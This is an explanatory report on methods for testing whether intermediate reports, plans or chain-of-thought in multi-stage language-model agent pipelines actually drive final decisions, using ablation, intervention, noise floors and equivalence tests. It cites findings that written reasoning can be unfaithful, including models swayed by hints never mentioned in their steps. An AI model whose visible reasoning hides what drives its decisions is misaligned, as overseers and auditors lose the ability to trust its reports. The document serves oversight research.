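# Testing whether intermediate reports in multi-stage AI agent systems affect the final decision

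## Agent pipelines, their written reports, and what it means for a report to matter

Many AI systems that use large language models work in stages. One model call might draw up a plan, another carry it out and another check the result, with text passing from each to the next. A plan or an analyst's report can shape the final decision, but the system might also have made the same decision without it. The text people can read, which is most of it, therefore may not explain how the system reached its decision, although people often treat it as if it does. Researchers test whether a report affects the decision by changing the report, running the later stages again and checking whether the decision changes.

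A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To work on a task over many steps, it needs software, called a scaffold, that keeps track of what has happened, connects the model to tools and calls it again with the results. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), the scaffold sits between the model and the outside environment and also structures the model's reasoning and planning. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) call the same layer a harness in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. They note that some authors use "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble beforehand, such as instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that runs them. In practice, the running program keeps rebuilding those parts, so one word can serve for both.

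The scaffold greatly affects what a model can do. In a comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% on 50 mobile-programming tasks under one scaffold and 12% under another. A finding about how a system uses its reports may therefore not hold when the model or the scaffold changes.

Each step of a scaffold is a stage, usually one model call or one agent with its own role. A report is any readable output of an intermediate stage, such as a plan, summary, checklist, critique or recommendation. Some systems produce many reports. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a nine-stage pipeline for business documents that writes a numbered file at every stage. The pipeline classifies an invoice or email, extracts its data, runs four rounds of validation, normalizes the line items, produces a decision and writes an audit log.

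People read such files to debug agents and check their work. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who build and use multi-agent systems. One thought developers needed detail to isolate bugs, while end users were better served by summaries that build trust. Another wanted logs that would let both groups follow the agents' communication step by step. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of survey respondents relied on people to validate what their agents produced. An expert who has to approve a recommendation can check it against the earlier reports.

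Other readers want to change the outcome. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist and a teacher who adjusts a score on a grading rubric. Both expect the final decision to change accordingly.

After something has gone wrong, auditors read the reports. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that sends an email disclosing information it should have withheld. The auditor must establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) proposes a rule for assigning responsibility. A planner, an executor and a critic answer the same multiple-choice question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the rule compares every answer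 with the correct one. If the planner was right, the executor was wrong and the critic did not correct the error, the executor is blamed. If all three were wrong, the planner is blamed. The rule is good for finding where an error first appeared, but when all three are wrong, the planner is blamed even if the executor ignored the plan and would have been wrong without it.

Better record-keeping does not close that gap. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace, the log of a run, records what each step did but not what it relied on. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) start from a similar complaint in *LEDGER*, that reviewers who can see every event still have to work out which ones mattered for a given conclusion.

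### An insurance claim in three stages

A hypothetical insurance system illustrates the difficulty. Stage 1 reads a claim file and extracts facts such as the policy's start date, the date of the loss and the amount. Stage 2 turns these facts into a risk report that ends with a recommendation. Stage 3 receives both the claim file and the risk report, and approves or refuses the claim.

Real insurers run systems roughly like this. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims over food spoiled in power cuts. Separate agents check the coverage, the weather and signs of fraud, and another works out the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary of their decisions for an employee, who makes the payment decision. By contrast, Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims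 fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

Suppose a customer of the invented insurer claims 4,200 euros for water damage, and the file contains a plumber's invoice dated two days before the reported leak. Stage 2 detects the mismatch, rates the risk as high and recommends refusal. Stage 3 refuses the claim. An auditor who opens the saved files finds a clear report followed by the decision it supports.

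Several different systems could have produced those files, and the customer has good reason to care which one did. Stage 3 may have based its decision on the report, and would have approved the claim if the report had rated the risk as low. Or it may have based its decision on the invoice date in the claim file, and would have refused the claim whatever the report said, or without a report at all. Or it may have refused because of the customer's postcode, which isn't in the risk report, in which case its agreement with the report is a coincidence.

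More records like these would not help much. If the recommendation and decision matched in 970 of 1,000 claims, the claim files could still explain nearly all the matches, because a suspicious invoice makes stage 2 more likely to give a high rating and stage 3 more likely to refuse the claim, even if stage 2 passes nothing to stage 3.

The agreement the auditor sees between the report and the decision that follows it is called self-consistency. Somov and colleagues warn that self-consistency does not establish reliance on the report, since a model can reach the same decision by a shortcut from its input. Such a shortcut is a direct route, which is any path by which information reaches the final decision without passing through the report under test. In the insurance system, the obvious direct route is the claim file, which stage 3 receives in full.

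To tell the possible systems apart, a tester has to replace the report with a chosen text and keep the rest of the input fixed. This is called an intervention and is written do(M = m), where M is the report and m is the chosen text. In this example, the tester would replace the high-risk report with one that rates the risk as low and recommends approval, leave the claim file unchanged, and run stage 3 again. If refusals turn into approvals more often than they do when stage 3 is rerun with the original report, the report affects the decision.

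That effect might still have little to do with the report's content. A replacement that is much shorter or oddly formatted could affect stage 3 regardless of its content. Causal use is a narrower notion, in which the final decision changes because the report's content changes.

Causal use also doesn't indicate quality. The tester's low-risk report contradicts the file, and a careful stage 3 might well refuse the claim anyway because of the invoice. That would be sensible claims handling, but it would also mean that an employee who corrects a mistaken risk report cannot count on the correction affecting the decision.

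### Signaling and listening

Researchers who train artificial agents to communicate ran into this problem earlier, in settings simple enough to analyse. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties. A sender shows positive signaling when its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A receiver shows positive listening when its behaviour changes with the message. Positive signaling does not guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore even the most informative messages, a point the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also stresses.

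Lowe and colleagues produced a clean case of this. They used reinforcement learning, or learning from trial and reward, to train pairs of agents to play small matrix games. In each round, both agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged symbols and then chose their actions at the same time. The symbols looked meaningful because an agent's symbol carried some information about its next action. Speaker consistency measures this as the mutual information between a message and the sender's next action, which is zero when the two are independent. In the smallest game, with two actions per player, it was 0.202.

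They then trained agents on a scrambled channel. Each agent sent its symbol as before, but its partner received a random one, so the symbol an agent sent could not influence its partner. Speaker consistency was 0.198, indistinguishable from the ordinary result. With a working channel, changing the message made almost no difference to the receiver's choice in 89.3% of the smallest test games and 99.9% of the largest.

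The symbols tracked the actions because a single network produced both, and its inner layers had already grouped the situations by which action to take. When separate networks produced the messages and actions, speaker consistency in the smallest game fell to 0.028. The receivers had little to gain from the messages because they could already see the payoff table, and a classifier given that table could predict the other player's action about as well without the message as with it.

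The payoff table corresponds to the claim file. The parallel goes further if one language model serves as both stage 2 and stage 3, because the same network then produces both the report and the decision. One would expect them to agree whether or not the report affects the decision.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on listening in a single situation. They compare the receiver's probabilities of acting one way or another after the actual message with the same probabilities averaged over the messages that the sender might have sent instead:

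influence = D_KL[ p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s) ]

In this formula, *a* is the receiver's action, *m* the message and *s* the situation. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose stage 3 refuses the water-damage claim with probability 0.9 after the high-risk report, and with probability 0.5 on average over the reports stage 2 might have written about that file. The influence is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. If both probabilities are 0.9, the influence is zero.

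This measure of influence can mislead anyone who hopes to correct reports by hand. If stage 2 always writes the same report about a given file, the average covers only that report and the influence is zero, even if stage 3 would follow a different report. Detecting that dependence requires intervening with a text that stage 2 would not have written.

Jaques and colleagues used their measure of influence as a training reward in games about shared resources. Receivers could ignore what they received, and influence was sparse, exceeding its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. The influence of reports could well be sparse too. A risk report that settles a few borderline claims but doesn't change the others would have a small average effect, yet it would matter a great deal to the customers who made those few claims.

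Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, have since applied this vocabulary to language models that exchange internal numerical states instead of text. They add a comparison with a message the sender produced for a different test case, which separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message at all.

### The first tests on language models

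For language models, the tests began with the written reasoning of a single model. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in these early studies, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers still use the manipulations.

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its steps before it answers. The reasoning comes first and the answer second, but "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one", as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put it. They took an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. Then they interfered with the samples:

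- Truncation cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left.
- Corruption put a mistake, which another model had written, into one sentence and let the reasoning continue from there.
- Paraphrasing reworded the opening part of the reasoning before the model went on.
- Padding replaced the whole text with rows of dots.

How much the reasoning mattered depended heavily on the task. It changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Corrupting the reasoning ranked the tasks in almost the same order, with AQuA scoring 0.52 and the easiest science questions 0.07 on a scale where zero means the answer never changed. Padding did not improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that the model only needed the extra computing time. Paraphrased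 reasoning did about as well as the original, so the benefit probably did not come from a code hidden in the wording.

On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the written text more than on any other test except AQuA. Comparing a system's accuracy with and without a report is therefore a poor guide to whether the system uses it. Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the larger model could often answer confidently without the reasoning. This was possible because the question stayed in the prompt throughout, just as the claim file stays available to stage 3.

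Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, came closer to testing a scaffold. Using the base model of Claude 1.3 and 1,200 questions from four tests, they compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question up. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes sub-questions and their answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, which uses separate calls, the model writes the sub-questions, answers each one in a fresh context without the original question, and then receives the original question with all the sub-answers. The sub-answers function as reports, but because the final call also includes the original question, the model could answer it without using them.

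| Method | Answers that changed after corruption | Sensitivity to truncation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 9.6% | 10.8 | 86.0% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 28.7% | 11.7 | 85.6% |
| Factored decomposition | 33.6% | 20.5 | 81.8% |

A higher truncation score means that the model needed more of the written text to reach its final answer. By both measures, answers depended most on the text under factored decomposition, which lowered accuracy by about four points. Even so, two thirds of its answers stayed the same when a step was corrupted. The model may have overlooked the mistake, corrected it using the original question, or not needed that step, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

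Another of their experiments produced a different ranking. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary chain of thought, 29.1 with chain-of-thought decomposition and 9.2 with factored decomposition. Splitting the question within a single text made the answer depend more on the written steps than ordinary chain of thought did, but it also made the answer more susceptible to a hint that Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw mentioned in those steps.

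## Planning the test: routes to the decision, the effect to measure and the number of runs

The hint in the last experiment reached the answer by a route that the written steps did not show. Before changing a report, a tester needs to find such routes, because they determine what to hold fixed and what the result will mean. The tester must also choose the effect to measure, the outcome and the number of cases in advance. A language model can change its decision even when nobody has altered anything, and a tester who chooses the wrong number of cases will mistake that variation for influence or miss real influence.

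### Drawing the routes

The easiest way to draw the map is to work backwards from the final decision, listing everything that goes into it. Besides the claim file and the risk report, stage 3 of the insurance system may receive the facts that stage 1 extracted, which are another report. If the scaffold keeps one running conversation, stage 3 also sees the drafts and search results that stage 2 worked from. Tools are another route, because an agent that can query the claims database can look up the invoice date even after the tester has removed it from both the file and the report.

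A model can also reach the decision through what it learned in training, and the tester cannot block that route. For example, a model that has learned to associate early invoices with fraud doesn't need a report to make the connection. This probably matters more for stronger models, since Somov and colleagues found that models able to solve a task directly depended less on the intermediate structures in their prompts.

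The report may affect the decision by more than one path. Stage 3 reads the text, but code might also extract the risk rating and refuse every high-risk claim. Rewriting the prose without changing the rating would then test only the path through Stage 3.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, traced paths like these through 40 popular open-source agent systems. They located 496 places where a program calls a language model, split the replies into 917 outputs with different uses, and followed the outputs through the code. Of these outputs, 437 (48%) either determined which operations ran or ran as code themselves. Including outputs that reach a decision through another model's prompt raises the share to 54%. In STORM, a research agent, such hand-offs formed chains of up to 12 steps. More than half of all outputs had two or more kinds of use. For example, a program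 may carry out a tool call and also store it in the conversation for the next model call to read.

A path in the code shows only that a report could influence the decision. Weng and colleagues measure reachability, which counts an output if it can reach a decision, "whether or not it changes a given run". They also found a path in Skyvern, a browser agent, that looked complete but wasn't. A policy engine denied a click in every test run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the denial, so the logs would have shown a clear refusal followed by the click. A missing path is therefore more conclusive than a present one, because a report that nothing downstream reads cannot affect the decision.

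The code that reads a report also limits how a tester can change it. STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". If a tester replaced an approving reply with "This topic is inappropriate", STORM would still approve the topic, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the reply's content doesn't matter. An optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, treats an empty or unreadable reply as permission. Deleting the check's reply could therefore change what the agent does without showing anything about how it uses the reply's content.

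### Choosing the effect

After mapping the routes, the tester can measure how much of a change's effect passes through each one. Suppose the insurer adds a fraud flag to a set of claim files. Stage 2 reads the flagged files and writes new reports, stage 3 reads both the files and the reports, and approvals fall from 70% to 40%. To find out how much of the fall came through the reports, the tester runs stage 3 on flagged files with the old reports and on unflagged files with the new reports, two combinations that would not occur in normal operation.

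| Approval rate | Old report | New report |
|---|---|---|
| Old file | 70% | 64% |
| Flagged file | 45% | 40% |

Y(x, m) is the approval rate when stage 3 receives file x and report m, and M(x) is the report that stage 2 writes about file x. The old file is x = 0 and the flagged file is x = 1.

Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 40 − 70 = −30 points

Direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 45 − 70 = −25 points

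Indirect effect, flagged file held fixed = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 40 − 45 = −5 points

Indirect effect, old file held fixed = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 64 − 70 = −6 points

The direct effect is the change the flag causes when the old report stays in place. The indirect effect is the change the new report causes when the file stays the same, and it is −5 or −6 depending on which file is used. Only −5 adds to this direct effect to give the total of −30. If the tester prefers −6, the matching direct effect is measured with the new report in place. It is 40 − 64 = −24, which again gives a total of −30.

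The new reports reduce approvals by 6 in 100 when the file has no flag and by 5 in 100 when it has one. This one-point difference is an interaction between the two routes. It may arise because the flag alone already leads stage 3 to refuse some of the claims that the new report would have led it to refuse.

A one-point gap between the two comparisons hardly matters here, but the gap can be as large as the effect itself. Suppose stage 3 refuses a claim if the flag appears in the file, the report or both. Switching to the new report turns an approval into a refusal when the old file is held fixed, but changes nothing when the flagged file is held fixed. Both results are correct. The first shows that the report can cause a refusal by itself, and the second shows that deleting the warning from the report will not get the claim approved if the file is also flagged. For anyone who hopes to correct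 reports, the relevant comparison is the one that uses the file as it will actually be.

Statisticians call the report in this arrangement a mediator, and they call these quantities natural direct and indirect effects. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same framework for agent pipelines, where a retrieved document can mediate the outcome as the report does here. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) applies the framework to a four-stage agent.

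An indirect effect may be small because stage 2 barely mentioned the flag or because stage 3 ignored what stage 2 wrote. To distinguish these, the tester can keep the file unchanged and compare the final decisions under two very different reports, do(M = low risk) and do(M = high risk). This measures only how stage 3 responds to the report. The effect can be much larger in magnitude than −5 points, because reversing the recommendation changes the report more than adding a sentence about a flag does.

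Any of these effects can average to zero even when individual decisions change. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) makes the general point that opposing responses can cancel. In Zhang and Emu's study, internal messages lowered a small model's accuracy on arithmetic problems by only one percentage point because two larger effects nearly cancelled. Receiving a message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the content about the right problem recovered 5.17 of those points.

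### Choosing the outcome

The obvious outcome to record is the decision to approve or refuse, because the customer cares about it and the tester can record it without knowing the right answer. But a yes-or-no outcome can miss a change in the probability of refusal. If a reassuring report lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.6, one run with the report and one without it will give the same decision more often than not.

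Recording the probability instead would catch that shift. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, distinguishes models that return only an output from those that also return its probability. With an output-only model, the tester has to run each version many times and count how often each decision occurs. Probabilities can also mislead. Zhang and Emu measured how far a message shifted the receiver's probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. Large shifts sometimes came with no gain in performance, and small ones with clear gains. The first token is a particularly poor proxy for the decision if stage 3 reasons for a page before deciding.

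Task success is the most common outcome in published work because benchmarks come with answers, but it is probably the worst choice for testing whether reports affect the decision. If the reports make ten decisions right and ten others wrong, the success rate doesn't change. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), two compressed versions of one model differed in accuracy by only 0.58 points on 1,000 arithmetic problems, even though 9.12% of the results went from right to wrong and 8.54% went from wrong to right. Task success also scores some interventions backwards, because a stage 3 that follows a deliberately false report gets its claims wrong.

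Approval rates can also hide the effect when the tester reverses every report, because some claims move towards approval and others towards refusal, and these changes cancel out. In that case, a better outcome to measure is whether the decision matches the new report's recommendation.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often the final decision changes when the system runs again with nothing altered. To measure it for a test of the risk report, the tester reruns stage 3 with the same claim file and original report.

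The plain re-run and the intervention should restart from the same point. If stage 2 also runs again in the plain re-run, it will write a slightly different report, and the floor will include the effect of that difference. Variation from an early stage can be large. In *AutoOnboarder* (2026), an agent prepared three times by the same procedure to fill in forms submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid cases.

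The closest published measurement to the insurance example comes from medicine. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients and recorded six yes-or-no decisions each time. Two runs on the same patient disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Most of the disagreement came from a few borderline cases, and all ten runs agreed for 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision.

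Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted it. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and the highest floors. Most of the models were small, so these values won't apply to a current system, but the spread is a good reason to measure the floor of the system being tested. An earlier pass over only four patients gave a floor of 13.6% for the main model, so a handful of cases is not enough.

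Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero does not always remove the noise, though many testers prefer this approach. It worked for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave inconsistent results in 2.3% of comparisons. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, also found that noise remained with coding agents. They collected 60,000 runs on a set of 500 programming tasks. The success rate of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points over ten passes, and temperature zero did not reduce the variation. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical before the wording diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Such divergence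 has more chances to occur when more stages follow a report.

Temperature zero also changes what the test measures if the real system runs at another setting. A report that moves the probability of refusal from 0.49 to 0.51 barely changes how often a system that samples its decisions will refuse, but at temperature zero it can flip the decision every time. It is better to test at the settings in use. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend mixing the altered and unaltered runs in random order, to guard against the provider updating the model without notice partway through the test.

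Some agents look much steadier than these. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the success rates of two agents had standard deviations of only 0.7 and 1.2 points over three complete runs. But individual decisions can change even when the success rate is steady. *AutoOnboarder* warns that variance in a score understates how many cases change, so the tester needs to count the changed decisions.

Even that count is an estimate. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) differed between two runs, and used that rate as its noise floor. One of its comparisons showed a gap of 4.42%, which counted as noise but would have counted as real if the floor had been slightly lower.

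Re-running the system unchanged also gives too low a baseline for most report tests, because a replacement report always brings new wording. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that required them to call software functions. In ten re-runs at temperature zero, only 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks ever changed result. Harmless changes to the prompt, such as putting neutral labels around the request, typically produced 11 to 58 times as much variation, though average accuracy hardly changed. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) includes such changes in its baseline by comparing 300 pairs of cases that differ only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of the decisions change. Tests of reports account for the effect of wording by adding control reports.

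### From changed decisions to an effect

Suppose the tester runs stage 3 three times on each of 200 claims, twice with the original report and once with a report that recommends the opposite. The decision differs between the two runs with the original report in 16 claims (8%). It differs between the first of those runs and the run with the reversed report in 44 claims (22%), which is 14 percentage points more.

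If the two percentages came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 200 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 200) ≈ 0.035

which gives a 95% interval of 14 ± 6.9, or about 7 to 21 points. The interval excludes zero, so ordinary run-to-run variation is an unlikely explanation.

They are not independent, though. Both come from the same claims, and both use the same first run. If that run happened to produce an unusual decision on a borderline claim, both later runs will probably differ from it. Suppose 10 claims changed in both comparisons, 34 only after the reversal and 6 only on the plain re-run. A paired calculation uses the 40 claims on which the comparisons disagree:

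√((0.20 − 0.14²) / 200) ≈ 0.030

Pairing narrows the interval to about 8 to 20 points without any extra runs. The gain can be much larger. For the model comparisons in Singh's survey of published results, pairing cut the number of test items needed to about a quarter.

It would be natural to read the 14 points as the size of the report's effect, and that would be a mistake. Bellibatlu and colleagues work out why. Let p be the probability that stage 3 refuses a claim with the original report, and q the probability with the new one. Two plain runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A plain run and an altered run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The difference between these is

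(q − p)(1 − 2p)

For a claim with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, two plain runs disagree 18% of the time, and a plain and an altered run disagree 50% of the time, an excess of 32 points for a shift of 40. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, the shift is still 40 points, but both pairs disagree half the time and the excess is zero. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, a plain and an altered run disagree less often than two plain runs do, 42% against 48%. A count of changed decisions can therefore miss the effect on claims whose decision was already close to even, where one might expect a report to matter most.

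Measuring the noise floor under both reports and averaging the two helps a little. The expected rate of changes then exceeds the floor by (q − p)², where p and q are the probabilities of a given decision under the two reports. This excess is never negative, but it is very small for small effects. A shift of 10 percentage points in the probability adds only one point to the rate of changes. A rate within the noise floor is therefore no evidence that a report has no effect.

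The solution is to record the direction of each change. Suppose that of the 44 decisions that changed after the reversal, 38 moved towards the new recommendation and 6 moved away from it. If the report had no effect, a change would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about once in a million tests. This calculation, the exact McNemar test, needs only one run of each version per claim. The same counts also give an average effect that is easier to interpret, because they show that a net 32 of 200 decisions, or 16 percentage points, followed the report.

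### More claims or more repeats

Running each claim five times would give the tester 1,000 pairs of decisions to compare, but there would still be only 200 claims. Repeats of one claim resemble each other and can't count as separate evidence. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation that comes from differences between cases, as opposed to differences between repeats of the same case. With n cases, m repeats and a correlation of ρ, the results are worth

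nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Forty cases with five repeats each and a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 67, not 200.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) tests tax agents with exactly that many cases and repeats. It avoids the problem by averaging the five repeats of each case, then resampling whole cases to calculate its intervals. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) likewise treats 180 results from 60 test situations as 60 clusters.

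Repeats make the estimate for each claim more precise, but only up to a point. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 independent attempts by models to improve their own scaffold and could reliably detect an average change in the score of about 6.5 points or more. If run-to-run noise was as large as it appeared, unlimited repeats would have lowered that threshold only to 5.9. A tester with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more claims rather than more repeats. Repeats are worth the money when the question concerns one particular claim, such as a refused claim that the customer is appealing.

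Repeated runs are also unavoidable when the system works on a single large task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve the same flight-delay model, with 52 identical runs for each pairing of agent and language model. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Removing a planner's report from such an agent and looking at three runs will therefore reveal very little, unless the effect is huge.

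### When nothing seems to change

Suppose a smaller test covers 50 claims, and 4 decisions change on a plain re-run and 5 after the reversal. The difference isn't significant, but that doesn't show that stage 3 ignores the report. Treating the two rates as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −9 to 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible both with no extra changes after the reversal and with 13 extra changes per 100 claims.

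*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that, for one model, a change in wording appeared to make a difference of 27.6 points, but the test could reliably detect only differences of 34.9 points or more. It acknowledges that an effect of that size could "neither be shown nor ruled out".

Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the tester sets a margin for what counts as negligible, say 3 points either way, and declares equivalence only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. (The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) The margin should depend on how the system is used. For an insurer that handles 100,000 claims a year, 3 points is 3,000 decisions, which may well be too many to call negligible. A margin chosen after seeing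 the data can't establish equivalence, because one can always find a margin wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins chosen this way as exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects without establishing equivalence.

Equivalence takes a lot of data. With a noise floor of 8%, and assuming that the report truly makes no difference, the number of claims needed is

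(1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.03² ≈ 1,400

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval, and the 1.282 gives the test 80% power (an 80% chance of declaring equivalence when it holds). The product 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 is the variance, per claim, of a difference between two independent 8% rates. Singh's planning formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.282, which gives only about 1,010 claims. With that many claims, the power is about 60% when the true difference is zero, because the estimate can fall outside the margin in either direction.

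The number of claims needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of 1 point would require about 12,600 claims. If the report has a small effect within the margin, the test needs even more claims.

Keeping track of direction also helps here, because the variance per claim is then the 8% rate of disagreement. About 760 claims are enough to show that the average shift towards the report's recommendation is smaller than 3 points. Many published tests are much smaller. Zhang and Emu tested for equivalence within 1 point using between 40 and 100 examples for each model and task, and none of the intervals they plotted fitted inside that margin.

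Testing more reports raises the chance of a false alarm. If nine reports have no effect and each is tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37% when the tests are independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* handled this by naming its four main comparisons before anyone looked at the results and applying a stricter threshold to the group.

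## Removing a stage, and the controls that removal needs

The simplest intervention, called an ablation, is to delete the report, rerun the rest of the system and count the decisions that change. This is easy to do, but the results are hard to interpret because deleting the report removes both its content and everything else it adds to the prompt.

Before running an ablation on the insurance system, the tester has to choose whether to remove the risk report or all of stage 2. If stage 2 also queries the claims database and leaves the results in the conversation, removing the stage removes those results too. To test the report alone, the tester should let stage 2 run as usual and save the system's state when it finishes the report. The tester then deletes every copy of the report, including any summary or quotation made elsewhere in the system, and re-runs every later stage from the saved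 point, because an old output from a stage that had read the report would reintroduce its content. Re-running the same claims from the same point with the report left in place provides the noise floor.

The test itself is worth checking first. Zhang and Emu's audit of messages between agents, discussed below, requires two checks that also work for text. First, putting the original message back through the replacement code must change nothing, or, in a system that samples its decisions, nothing beyond the noise floor. Second, if the code hides the message from the receiver altogether, swapping one message for another must make no difference. If it does, the message is reaching the receiver by a route the tester has missed.

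### What else disappears with the report

Deleting the report shortens the prompt, which reduces the computation available to the model, because a language model does a roughly fixed amount for each token it reads or writes. The deletion also changes the prompt's format and may remove a cue, since a heading like "Risk report" can make stage 3 look harder for problems whatever the text under it contains.

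Moghe and Chin (2026) ran into this problem in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In their system, five explorer agents studied the examples and wrote up the patterns they found. Definer agents then read those reports and wrote programs to transform the grids. The definers also had a scratchpad, a tool for notes that no other agent could read. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in reasoning switched off.

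With two attempts per puzzle, the system solved 57.50% of 400 puzzles with the scratchpad and 51.75% without it, a loss of 5.75 points (95% interval 2.50 to 9.00). Removing the scratchpad also cut the cost per puzzle by 32%. Moghe and Chin say that they cannot tell whether the scratchpad helped because of the extra tokens, the private space separate from the output, or both. The ablation also can't rule out that the tool's presence prompted the model to slow down.

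Moghe and Chin's other ablation, which tests the revision step, is easier to interpret. When a program worked on at least half of a puzzle's examples but not all of them, the definer saw the program's failures and could submit one revision. Moghe and Chin measured the value of revising by scoring the first submissions from the same run. The initial prompt never mentioned revision, so expecting a second chance could not have changed how the definers wrote their first programs. Revision added only 0.75 points, with an interval that includes zero.

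When a stage is removed, another part of the system sometimes takes over its work. *PublicAgent* (2025) removes one agent at a time from a data-analysis system and has the orchestrator, the model that coordinates the others, do that agent's job. Across five models, the versions without the analysis agent lost 76% to 100% of their comparisons with the full system. This test compares a specialist with the orchestrator doing the same job, although *PublicAgent* presents it as isolating each agent's contribution. It can't show whether the later agents relied on what the specialist wrote.

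The benefit of extra computation can be mistaken for the benefit of communication. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examines the tables of nine published studies of multi-agent systems. Five of them allow the same system to be compared with both a single answer from one model and several independent answers combined without any messages. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it had no lead over the combined answers. Most of those 53 leads over the single answer were small enough to be noise, and the nine studies are not a random sample, since six of them are sceptical audits. Still, a tester who removes a stage and sees accuracy fall should check whether using the same computation elsewhere would restore it.

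Matching computation across systems is hard. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares systems by the number of thinking tokens requested, because the returned counts were unreliable. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising the requested budget from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens lengthened a single agent's visible text only from 254 to 275 words.

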